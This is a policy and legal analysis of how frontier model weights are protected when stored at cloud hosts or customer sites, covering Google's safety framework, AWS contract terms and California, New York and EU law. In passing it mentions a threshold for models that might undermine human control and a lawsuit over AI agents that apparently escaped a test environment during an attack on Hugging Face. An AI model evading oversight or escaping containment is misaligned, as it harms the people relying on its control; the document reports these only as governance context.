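The recommended level is therefore a default that Google may depart from. As a reason for doing so, Google argues that stronger protection for its own model has limited benefit if similar models with weaker security are already publicly available. This is convincing when anyone can download a similar model, but much less so when the other model is merely easier to steal.

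Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google and a rival have equally dangerous models, and that each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If Google halves its own risk, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5 per cent. The reduction is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5 if the rival's model did not exist, so the rival's poor security barely reduces the value of Google's effort.

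The comparison has two other problems. Google usually cannot inspect a rival's security, so it would often be guessing. And if every developer may cite the others' security to justify its own, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google partly recognises this when it writes that its recommended levels will only be effective if the whole field applies them, but that remark could justify waiting for others as easily as going first.

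Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model stealthy and aware enough of its situation that it might undermine human control. Google has still more discretion at these thresholds because it recommends no security level for either, so the only test is whether it judges security to be adequate.

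### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a telephone company wants to run a future Gemini model in its own machine room. The model has reached the weapons threshold, for which Google recommends Level 2+. The room has decent commercial security, roughly SL2, but the company does not vet its technicians and nobody watches the logs at night.

Google would first have to address misuse. It defines releases to entities outside Google as external deployments, so its reviewers would need a safety case, a written argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptable. They would then consider the security of the weights. The room appears to fall short of Level 2+ because it has almost nothing to stop an insider. But Google introduces its list of measures with "may include, for example", so it could argue that hardware encryption protects the weights from the technicians instead. That might be a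 good argument, because who the technicians are matters less if they cannot read the weights.

Even if the reviewers agree that the room is below Level 2+, Google could still go ahead by finding that a rival protects a similar model no better.

| What happens | What the framework implies |
|---|---|
| Google finds the room below Level 2+ and has no other ground for calling it adequate | Google may not go ahead |
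| Google finds the room below Level 2+ but as secure as the homes of comparable models | Google may go ahead |
| Google checks its own data centres and never assesses the room | Unclear, because the rule concerns "the model weights" and does not mention each copy |
| The telephone company refuses an inspection | No set consequence |
| The company lets its security slip a year later | No set consequence, though Google might revise its risk assessment |

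The question in the third row should be easy to answer, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Google could answer it by writing "every copy of the model weights" in the framework.

The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because Google mainly reassesses a model when its capabilities grow, and moving the weights to a less secure building doesn't make the model more capable. Google may update its assessments after incidents, and it promises to review its adherence to the framework at least once a year. If a model past a CCL posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google would "aim" to share relevant information with the authorities, but it does not commit to taking the weights back.

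The outcome would be much the same for a model that could automate AI research. The recommended security level would rise to 4, which should rule out hosting the weights in an ordinary machine room, but the same exceptions apply.

### Gemini in other people's buildings

The example is close to what Google already sells. Google Distributed Cloud runs on customers' premises and ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. Google Cloud announced that it would bring Gemini to systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which customers can buy from Google or another seller. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described that model as the first proprietary frontier model available on premises, when Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models this way. Google was thus the first of the three to allow its weights in customers' buildings, although it needs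 other companies' data centres least.

Early adopters of on-premises Gemini include three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Google designed Level 2+ against insiders and non-state attackers, but a government agency that runs the machine room is part of a state and has physical access. There is no sign that any customer has tried to extract the weights. But if a model past the weapons threshold went to such a site, Google could meet its recommended level without a defence designed to stop the agency from taking them.

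Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, hosts Google's weights, much as other companies host Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat in April 2026 that either Cirrascale or its customer owns the hardware that runs Gemini. "It is completely outside of Google," he said in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. VentureBeat contrasts the arrangement with Google Distributed Cloud, while Cirrascale markets it as Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Both descriptions can be correct if Google supplies the software and Cirrascale the machines. Either way, the phrase "security infrastructure at Google" does not comfortably describe Cirrascale's servers.

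Google does protect these copies, but the evidence comes from its product pages. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes "dedicated Google-managed hardware" at the customer's site. It also links to training material on protecting the weights while the model is running, using confidential computing and remote attestation (a check on what software a distant machine is running). Dell, which sells servers for the service, also advertises confidential computing and model attestation. If these features work as intended, they could protect the weights better than a customer's promise would, but Google could change them without amending its safety framework.

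Google's reports on individual models help explain why the framework has not yet prevented Google from installing its models on customers' premises. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached no CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model TechTarget described, had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is an early warning that a CCL may be near. Google confirmed that the model had not reached the CCL, so it could put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a customer's building without meeting any of the recommended security levels.

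Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a more powerful variant, had reached the weapons threshold, and only later analysis cleared it. Where Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it promises to "mitigate accordingly". A cautious reading would apply the recommended security level to every copy until the doubt is resolved. Otherwise, if the model turned out to have reached the CCL, its weights could already have been stored in a data center without adequate security.

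Google was more careful about who could use its next generation of models. On 30 September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The mitigations chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training, safeguards while the model is in use, monitoring after launch, control of the AI itself and trusted access, but no separate section on the security of the weights.

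### Who could say no

A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research group, gave a personal and broadly favourable assessment in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher called the new edition "a meaningful improvement" and thought the stronger security standard was especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. The assessment describes Google as committing to that standard, but Google's own word, "recommending", is more accurate given the exceptions.

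The researcher mainly criticised Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google may involve external experts "as needed" but does not explain when, how or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. The researcher also found the new governance section thin. In it, Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating disagreements, but does not identify who makes which decision or who can block a deployment.

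When Gemini's weights are held outside Google, Google does not identify anyone who must approve the customer's site. This matters because the staff who sell Gemini to a telephone company and the staff who assess that company's machine room both work for Google, and their disagreements would go to executives responsible for both sales and safety. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest over hosting deals, but its policy at least identifies the officer who must review major contracts.

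The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of five companies, including Google DeepMind, had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. This finding describes the group, so it does not establish that Google's framework has all three faults, but the GovAI researcher had independently criticized Google for its lack of clear decision authority. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either critic.

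Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate compliance frameworks for regulators. Google had not, which the researcher tentatively welcomed. Readers therefore have fewer documents to compare, but Google's single framework has no provision for a site like Cirrascale's.

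## What the hosts' own frameworks and customer terms promise

Amazon and Microsoft have also published safety frameworks, but they wrote them for their own models. The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks therefore matters more than it would if the hosts had made their own public promises about Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Most of what a host promises about a customer's weights is in its contracts, and outsiders can read only the standard versions.

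### Safety frameworks for the host's own models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Microsoft tests its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, rates the risk from low to critical, and strengthens security as the rating rises. For a high-risk model, it promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's SL3. It encrypts the weights, limits who can access them, and has testers imitate attackers trying to steal them. For a critical-risk model, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but says these practices still have to mature.

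Microsoft's framework covers another developer's model if Microsoft "substantially" fine-tunes it, which means using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If OpenAI had trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Microsoft would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. Ordinary product adjustments use far less. Even if Microsoft passed that threshold, it would be assessing its modified version, and the framework would still not cover the original OpenAI weights that Microsoft hosts.

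One sentence in Microsoft's framework could be read as covering other developers' models. Microsoft says it also assesses "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and it gives baseline security to every model it assesses. Read literally, this would require Microsoft to protect GPT-6 Astra, which is presumably in scope for such laws, with OpenAI as the responsible developer. But Microsoft describes the framework elsewhere as one for its own models, and it probably meant the models for which the laws hold Microsoft responsible.

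Microsoft made a similar distinction in its voluntary commitments of July 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised to refer customers to OpenAI's own test results for OpenAI's models on Azure, and to arrange independent tests for models it might train itself. Another Microsoft document from 2023 described one safety process the two companies shared, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models past agreed capability thresholds before their release. A host and a developer can evidently run such a process together, but the 2026 framework does not mention the board.

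Amazon's 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon". In a report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Amazon says it uses the framework to assess Nova, its own model family. The framework sets three thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses any of them unless it has suitable safeguards. Amazon does not commit to a RAND security level in the framework.

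The appendix is more useful to a tenant because it covers the security of the whole company, including the data centres where Claude runs. The people who build and operate the data centres cannot log in to the software on the machines. Staff who do not normally work in a data centre must apply for temporary access and give a reason. Amazon monitors physical access by video and keeps the records for at least ten years. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had records of physical access that its hosts could not alter, and Amazon's records do not resolve that doubt because Amazon keeps them itself. The appendix describes current practice but does not promise other developers that it will continue.

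Google's position is similar. Google uses its framework to decide whether it may develop or release a model further, but Anthropic makes those decisions for Claude. Claude's weights on Google Cloud therefore appear to fall outside the framework, although the same buildings and security staff may well protect both Claude's weights and Gemini's.

| Host | Models its framework covers | Does it cover another developer's weights? | Security promised for covered models |
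|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own, and others' models that it substantially fine-tunes | Only in Microsoft's modified version | Against most cybercrime groups and insiders at high risk; more at critical risk |
| Amazon | Its own | No | Measures against unauthorised access to weights, with no RAND level |
| Google | Its own | Apparently not | Recommended levels from 2+ to 4 |

Hosts have a reasonable case for leaving tenants' models out of these frameworks, which start with tests of what a model can do. Amazon could not run all its tests on Claude without much deeper access than Anthropic would want a competitor to have. But a host could protect a tenant's weights without testing the model, by accepting the developer's own rating and promising the security it gives its own models at the same level. Microsoft, for example, could treat an OpenAI model rated High as it treats a high-risk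 model of its own.

Companies that only rent out machines have even less reason to write a framework of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, but not Oracle or CoreWeave, two large suppliers of AI computing. METR was comparing developers' policies, so this omission does not show that either company has weak security or promises its customers nothing, but it does mean that a developer moving its weights to a specialist host should expect to find the host's promises in a contract.

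### What AWS offers a customer who does not bargain

Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run on AWS, but AWS's standard terms are only a starting point for working out what it has promised them, because developers that spend billions of dollars on computing negotiate private contracts. AWS's Service Terms allow for such contracts by applying alongside either the standard Customer Agreement or an "other agreement". The private terms are probably stricter about security, but outsiders cannot check. Under the standard agreement, even the existence of negotiations counts as AWS's confidential information. Azure and Google Cloud have their own terms, so AWS's clauses are not evidence of what those companies promise.

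Cloud companies divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the software that separates one customer's virtual machines from another's. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. A developer that rents servers has to update their operating systems, set their firewalls, control its own staff's access and choose how to encrypt its files. AWS would have to fix a flaw in the servers' hardware.

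The division of work does little to define how well AWS has to do its part. In its Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". "Your Content" includes data that a customer transfers to AWS for storage or processing, so it covers weights on rented servers. But AWS provides its services "as is" and gives no warranty that content will be secure. To show that AWS had broken the agreement, the developer would therefore have to show that AWS's measures were unreasonable, not just that the weights had been stolen.

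### The promise about AWS's own staff

AWS is much more definite about its employees' access. Under the Customer Agreement, it may access a customer's content only as necessary to run the service or obey the law. In the Service Terms, AWS goes further for servers built on the Nitro System, the design that came up in the dispute over Claude's weights. It says its personnel have no access to customers' content on these servers and "no technical means or APIs" for reading or copying it. AWS says this protection also covers data that customers send to a graphics processor or other AI chip. For maintenance, staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, and AWS says none of them gives access to customer data.

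In a presentation, AWS (2026) described these restrictions as "legally binding, not just technical documentation". Its contract supports this, because the Service Terms prevail if they conflict with the Customer Agreement. The Customer Agreement's disclaimer of all warranties therefore should not cancel the statement about staff in the Service Terms, and a developer could argue that AWS is in breach if any employee turns out to have a means of access.

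AWS also promises in the Service Terms not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer's products. In Habryka's scenario, an Amazon executive orders staff to copy Claude. If Anthropic rented the servers under these terms, the copying would break the promise about access, and using the copy to improve Nova would break the promise about competition. Neither Amazon's safety framework nor Anthropic's covers the scenario as directly. However, the prospect of breaching a contract might not deter an executive who was willing to steal the weights.

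These promises fit rented servers better than they fit Bedrock, the marketplace where AWS itself runs the models. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, an AWS post from December 2025, explains that Bedrock runs models in an Amazon account that the developers cannot enter. AWS presents this as protection for users, since Anthropic cannot see their prompts, but it also means that Anthropic cannot monitor its weights there. Because "Your Content" means content connected with the customer's own account, weights in Amazon's account may fall outside the definition. A private supply contract probably governs them instead.

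Mantle is the newer system for running models on Bedrock, and its title suggests that AWS wanted to bring the restrictions on staff to the marketplace too. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post from mid-2026, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, claimed without giving details that Mantle has "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". She also wrote that AWS considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models, which comes close to accepting a public duty for models that others developed. But the post is mainly about preventing people from misusing Claude, and it does not commit AWS to any level of security for the weights.

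### Certificates instead of inspections

A developer on standard terms cannot send its own people to check any of this. Customers who rent AWS servers waive "any right of physical access" to them. They can read AWS's compliance documents, which describe its controls, and rely on outside reviews such as NCC Group's 2023 examination of Nitro. AWS has millions of customers, and letting them all into its data centres would make those centres less secure. An outside reviewer may also understand the hardware better than most customers would. But NCC Group reviewed the design as it was then, and Anthropic cannot infer from that review that a particular building has followed the rules recently.

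AWS asks for more when it installs its own equipment in customers' buildings, through a product called Outposts. The customer must give AWS staff prompt access to inspect the equipment, keep nearly everyone else away from it, and accept that it may contain tamper monitoring. AWS also withdraws any security commitment that depends on its controlling the building. A developer might want much the same inspection rights, access limits and tamper monitoring for its weights in an AWS data centre. AWS evidently considers these protections practical when its own property is at risk, though inspecting a few racks in a customer's building is easier than admitting customers to a data centre they share.

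The Customer Agreement also does not require AWS to tell a customer about a security breach, though it does require twelve months' notice before AWS discontinues an important feature. The Service Terms incorporate a separate data processing addendum for "Customer Data", but AWS's privacy page uses that term for personal data that customers upload, such as names and medical records. Model weights do not fit that category well, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the addendum for notice of a theft.

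### A leak through the hardware

Suppose a developer rents AWS servers on standard terms and configures everything correctly. A hardware flaw lets another customer read the servers' memory, and over a month that customer copies the weights of the developer's best model.

Amazon owes the developer nothing under Amazon's own safety framework, because Amazon did not develop the model. Google's framework would not have helped either if the leak had happened on Google Cloud, and Microsoft's would have helped on Azure only if Microsoft had substantially fine-tuned the model. Amazon would still have a strong reason to repair the flaw quickly, since its own models run on the same kind of server.

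The standard terms give the developer some basis for a claim against AWS. The shared responsibility model makes AWS responsible for fixing the hardware, but the page describing that model is not part of the contract, so the developer would have to rely on the promise of reasonable measures. If nobody had known about the flaw, AWS could cite its outside reviews to argue that it had acted reasonably. The developer would have a better case if AWS had known for six months and done nothing. If the thief were an AWS employee, the developer could also rely on the statement that staff have no means of access. An arbitrator would normally decide an American developer's claim, without a jury. The loser could appeal under the arbitration association's appeal rules, but a court could review the award only to a limited extent.

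Even if the developer won, it might recover very little money. The agreement rules out compensation for the value of the customer's content, for lost profits and for indirect losses, and caps any other compensation at the fees the customer paid for the affected services over the previous twelve months. Suppose the developer paid $50 million a month for these servers, so the cap is $600 million, and lost the following amounts (all figures are invented).

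| Loss | Amount | Could the developer recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights | $1 billion | No |
| Lost sales | $2 billion | No |
| Investigating the theft and moving the model | $20 million | Perhaps, if an arbitrator counts these as direct losses |

The developer could recover at most $20 million of its $3.02 billion loss, or less than 1 per cent. The cap makes no difference here because the agreement excludes the two largest losses. A large developer that negotiated only a higher cap would gain nothing. It would need to remove the exclusion for the value of its content. The cap would matter a great deal to a small developer that paid $10,000 a month, because it would be $120,000.

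The limits do not apply where the law forbids them, and for customers in the European Union they do not protect a party that was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. AWS revised these European terms in September 2025, according to *What's Changed*, its log of changes to the agreement. A developer could also ask a court to stop AWS from misusing the developer's intellectual property. That might help if Amazon itself had the copy, but it would do little about a copy held by an unknown thief.

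The developer can close its account at any time and take its weights elsewhere. But if it has reserved servers at a discount, it generally has to keep paying for them until the term ends. The agreement makes no exception for a customer who leaves because of a security failure.

People harmed by someone using the stolen model would have no rights under the contract, because AWS excludes claims by outsiders. They might still sue AWS under general law. AWS could then try to pass the cost to the developer, which has agreed to cover AWS's losses from outside claims concerning the developer's "use of the Services". The developer would argue that a flaw in AWS's hardware had nothing to do with its use of the services. If it lost that argument, it could owe AWS more than AWS could owe it for the leak, because the liability cap does not apply to this obligation.

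## What the laws on frontier AI require of developers and of hosts

California can now fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, whereas before the developer risked little more than embarrassment. New York will gain a similar power on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own security rules for the most capable models. All of these laws put the duty on the company that trained or supplies the model. A company that only stores and runs someone else's model has no duty under them, although its weak security can put the developer in breach.

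### Who counts as a developer in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework.

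Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, so a specialist host such as CoreWeave could run Claude on a hundred thousand chips without becoming one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models and may well be large frontier developers. If so, each must publish a framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which most naturally means the models it trained. On that reading, SB 53 can require Google to follow its promises about Gemini but gives it no duty to protect Claude, even if both models run in the same building.

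One clause could be read to cover hosts. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before "deploying a new frontier model", which means making it available to a third party. Amazon does this when it adds a new version of Claude to Bedrock, and the clause is not expressly limited to a developer's own models. However, a large developer's report has to summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework. That makes little sense for a model another company tested, so a court would probably limit the duty to the developer's own models. Even if the duty did apply to Amazon, the company could fulfil it by publishing information, without improving its physical security.

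California came closer to regulating hosts in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a very capable model. The aim was to find out who was training what, and the bill would not have required operators to guard a customer's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

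### What a Californian framework must cover

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. One is cybersecurity, where the developer must explain how it stops "internal or external parties" from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. The state sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing fairly modest practices.

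The reference to internal and external parties covers a host's technicians whether or not they count as insiders, which is the question that divided Habryka and Karnofsky. A developer therefore cannot leave them out by deciding that they are insiders, though it could still describe weak measures against them.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased", so the word is as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's compliance framework. The cybersecurity item could cover only models that have not yet launched, or all weights the developer keeps private. Developers must give "the release date of the frontier model" in the transparency report, which suggests the narrower reading. The wider reading makes better sense of the rule, since a thief can do as much harm with the weights the day after launch as the day before.

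The narrow reading would also limit the state's enforcement power less than it seems to. A developer has to comply with its whole framework, including promises the law does not require. If it promises to protect all its weights against criminal gangs, wherever they are stored, the Attorney General can enforce that promise. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so a developer that keeps weights on other companies' machines has reason to address those risks in its framework. But if a developer's framework covers only its own systems, SB 53 does not extend it to a host's.

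Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on seriousness, if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company that could count as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but the law does not specify whether each substandard data centre holding the weights counts as a separate violation.

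Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. After discovering such an incident, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A host that notices the theft first has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, and AWS's standard Customer Agreement does not require AWS to tell its customer. A technician at the host may file a report as a member of the public. But SB 53 protects only certain employees of frontier developers against retaliation, so a technician at a specialist host would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

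### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act with SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Nobody can therefore enforce the act yet, as of December 2026.

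New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* again places its duties on companies that train frontier models, so it does not cover a company that only hosts them. In the official text from the New York State Senate, the legislature declares that safety will depend in part on "frontier developers taking due care". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act covers models developed or operated in New York. A data centre there could therefore help bring a developer under the act without bringing in the data centre's owner.

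New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but as in California, a theft of weights counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. The final act does not protect whistleblowers or require outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but other accounts give $3 million for repeat violations.

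New York's regulator may matter more to hosts than the size of the fine. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The department already requires banks and insurers to set minimum security practices for outside companies that hold their data. If it took the same approach to AI, hosts would still answer to developers rather than to the department. But the department could ask developers to explain how they secure weights on a host's machines, or perhaps to write certain terms into their contracts with hosts.

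Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union's security rules

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

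This is the closest any of the three laws comes to regulating a host's facilities. Anthropic cannot use Amazon's ownership of the servers as an excuse to the Commission, because the infrastructure needs adequate protection whoever owns it. But the duty to arrange that protection remains Anthropic's, because Amazon is not Claude's provider.

The act does not define "adequate", but companies can turn to a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers dangerous capabilities and the theft of weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. A provider may show in other ways that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all signed the code, but each signed for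 the models it provides itself.

The Code requires each signatory to list the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. Stein-Perlman wanted this kind of list from OpenAI, and Anthropic dropped one from its policy in 2026. However, a signatory may give its list to regulators without publishing it in full.

Several of the measures still apply when the weights are on another company's premises. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists among them a secure internal registry of every device and location where a signatory stores its weights. A copy in a data centre run by Volta would have to be in Anthropic's registry. Signatories also have to restrict physical access to data centres to "required personnel only" and arrange regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices. OpenAI's promise of access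 controls and inspections at its hosting sites closely resembles this measure.

The measures against insiders fit hosts less well. They include background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights. Amazon is Anthropic's contractor in the ordinary sense, but the drafters probably didn't expect Anthropic to vet every Amazon technician. Anthropic could reasonably rely on Amazon's own checks, as long as it knew what they were.

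Like SB 53, the Code refers to protecting "unreleased" weights, but here the meaning is clearer. Signatories have to keep up their security until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. A model on sale through Bedrock is therefore still covered. (Signatories may exempt a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, which probably takes in many older models.)

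Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is killed or injured. The EU's AI Office could therefore learn of a theft that California law does not require developers to report.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start to demand information, examine models and order recalls. The Commission's power to fine providers was due to begin on the same day. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far more than a single violation could cost in California.

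In Europe, a different law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, requires cloud companies to manage the risks to their services and to report significant incidents. A regulator could use it against a host whose technicians are careless. But these duties are the same for a model's weights as for a retailer's sales records, and they do not become stricter when a developer promises the public a higher level of protection.

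| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties in force; enforcement powers due since August 2026 |
| Who has the duty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Security required for weights | What the developer's framework promises | Much the same | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |
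| Reporting a theft of weights | 15 days, only after death or injury | 72 hours, only after death or injury | Five days for signatories of the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation; some accounts give $3 million for repeats | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| Duty on a company that only hosts | None | None | None under these rules |

### Whether federal law overrides the states

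President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes its aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for models that run on government premises. No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws by November 2026. That month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still described California as starting to implement SB 53 and the federal government as working through similar questions.

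### A theft at a host

Suppose a developer's framework promises to protect the weights of its best model against criminal groups and insiders, wherever the developer stores them. The developer places a copy with a host that lets technicians work alone and keeps no record of what they do. In March 2027, when all three laws apply, a technician copies the weights and sells them to a criminal group.

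In California, the Attorney General would first have to show that the document containing the promise is the framework SB 53 requires, and that the promise extends to the host's machines. The theft alone would not prove a violation, because even a system that is likely to stop such thieves will sometimes fail. The Attorney General would need evidence that the protection was below the promised level before the theft. Most of that evidence would belong to the host, which in this case kept no records. The lack of records might be the best evidence, since it's hard to claim protection against insiders if nobody monitors what they do.

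A developer might be penalized even if the host lied to it about security. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no similar exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. As the law is worded, a deceived developer could avoid a penalty for telling the public that its weights were safe and still have to pay one for not securing them as its framework required. Its good faith would presumably make the violation less serious and the penalty smaller.

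A case in New York would probably look much the same. In Europe, the Commission would ask whether the protection was adequate, even if the developer had broken no promise, and it could impose a fine only if the developer had acted intentionally or negligently. An honest developer is better off under that rule. If it had inspected the site and the host had hidden the problem, it could argue that it had taken proper care. If it had accepted a general security certificate and asked nothing about technicians, the Commission would have a good argument that it had been negligent.

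None of the frontier AI laws makes the host liable. However, the developer could sue the host under their contract, a regulator might act under general cybersecurity law, and the technician could go to prison.

If the gang then used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have to report the theft in California and New York, and could face a further penalty for failing to do so. The patient's family could not sue for penalties under SB 53. They could sue the developer, the host or both for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness led to the death. In their defense, the companies would certainly cite the criminal decisions that came between the unlocked server and the attack on the hospital.

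### Complaints and lawsuits so far

No regulator appears to have acted against a developer over weights held by a host. The closest complaint, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In September 2026 it argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. A complaint about a host would also compare a developer's published commitment with what the developer did. But the Midas Project would have far less evidence for it, because hardly anyone can see into a data centre, whereas a document missing from a website is visible to the public.

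California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In late September his office announced a formal demand for information and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The cover of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The July attack fell outside SB 53, and Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*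 that OpenAI itself had asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The case is about AI agents that escaped from a test environment, so even if the state won completely, the ruling would not settle what a developer owes the public when the company hosting its model weights is careless.

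But the choice of law matters for hosts, because California's unfair competition law applies to businesses in general. If a cloud company falsely told customers that none of its employees could access their data, the Attorney General could sue it directly, regardless of who had trained the model. However, he would be enforcing the host's own statements, not the developer's framework.

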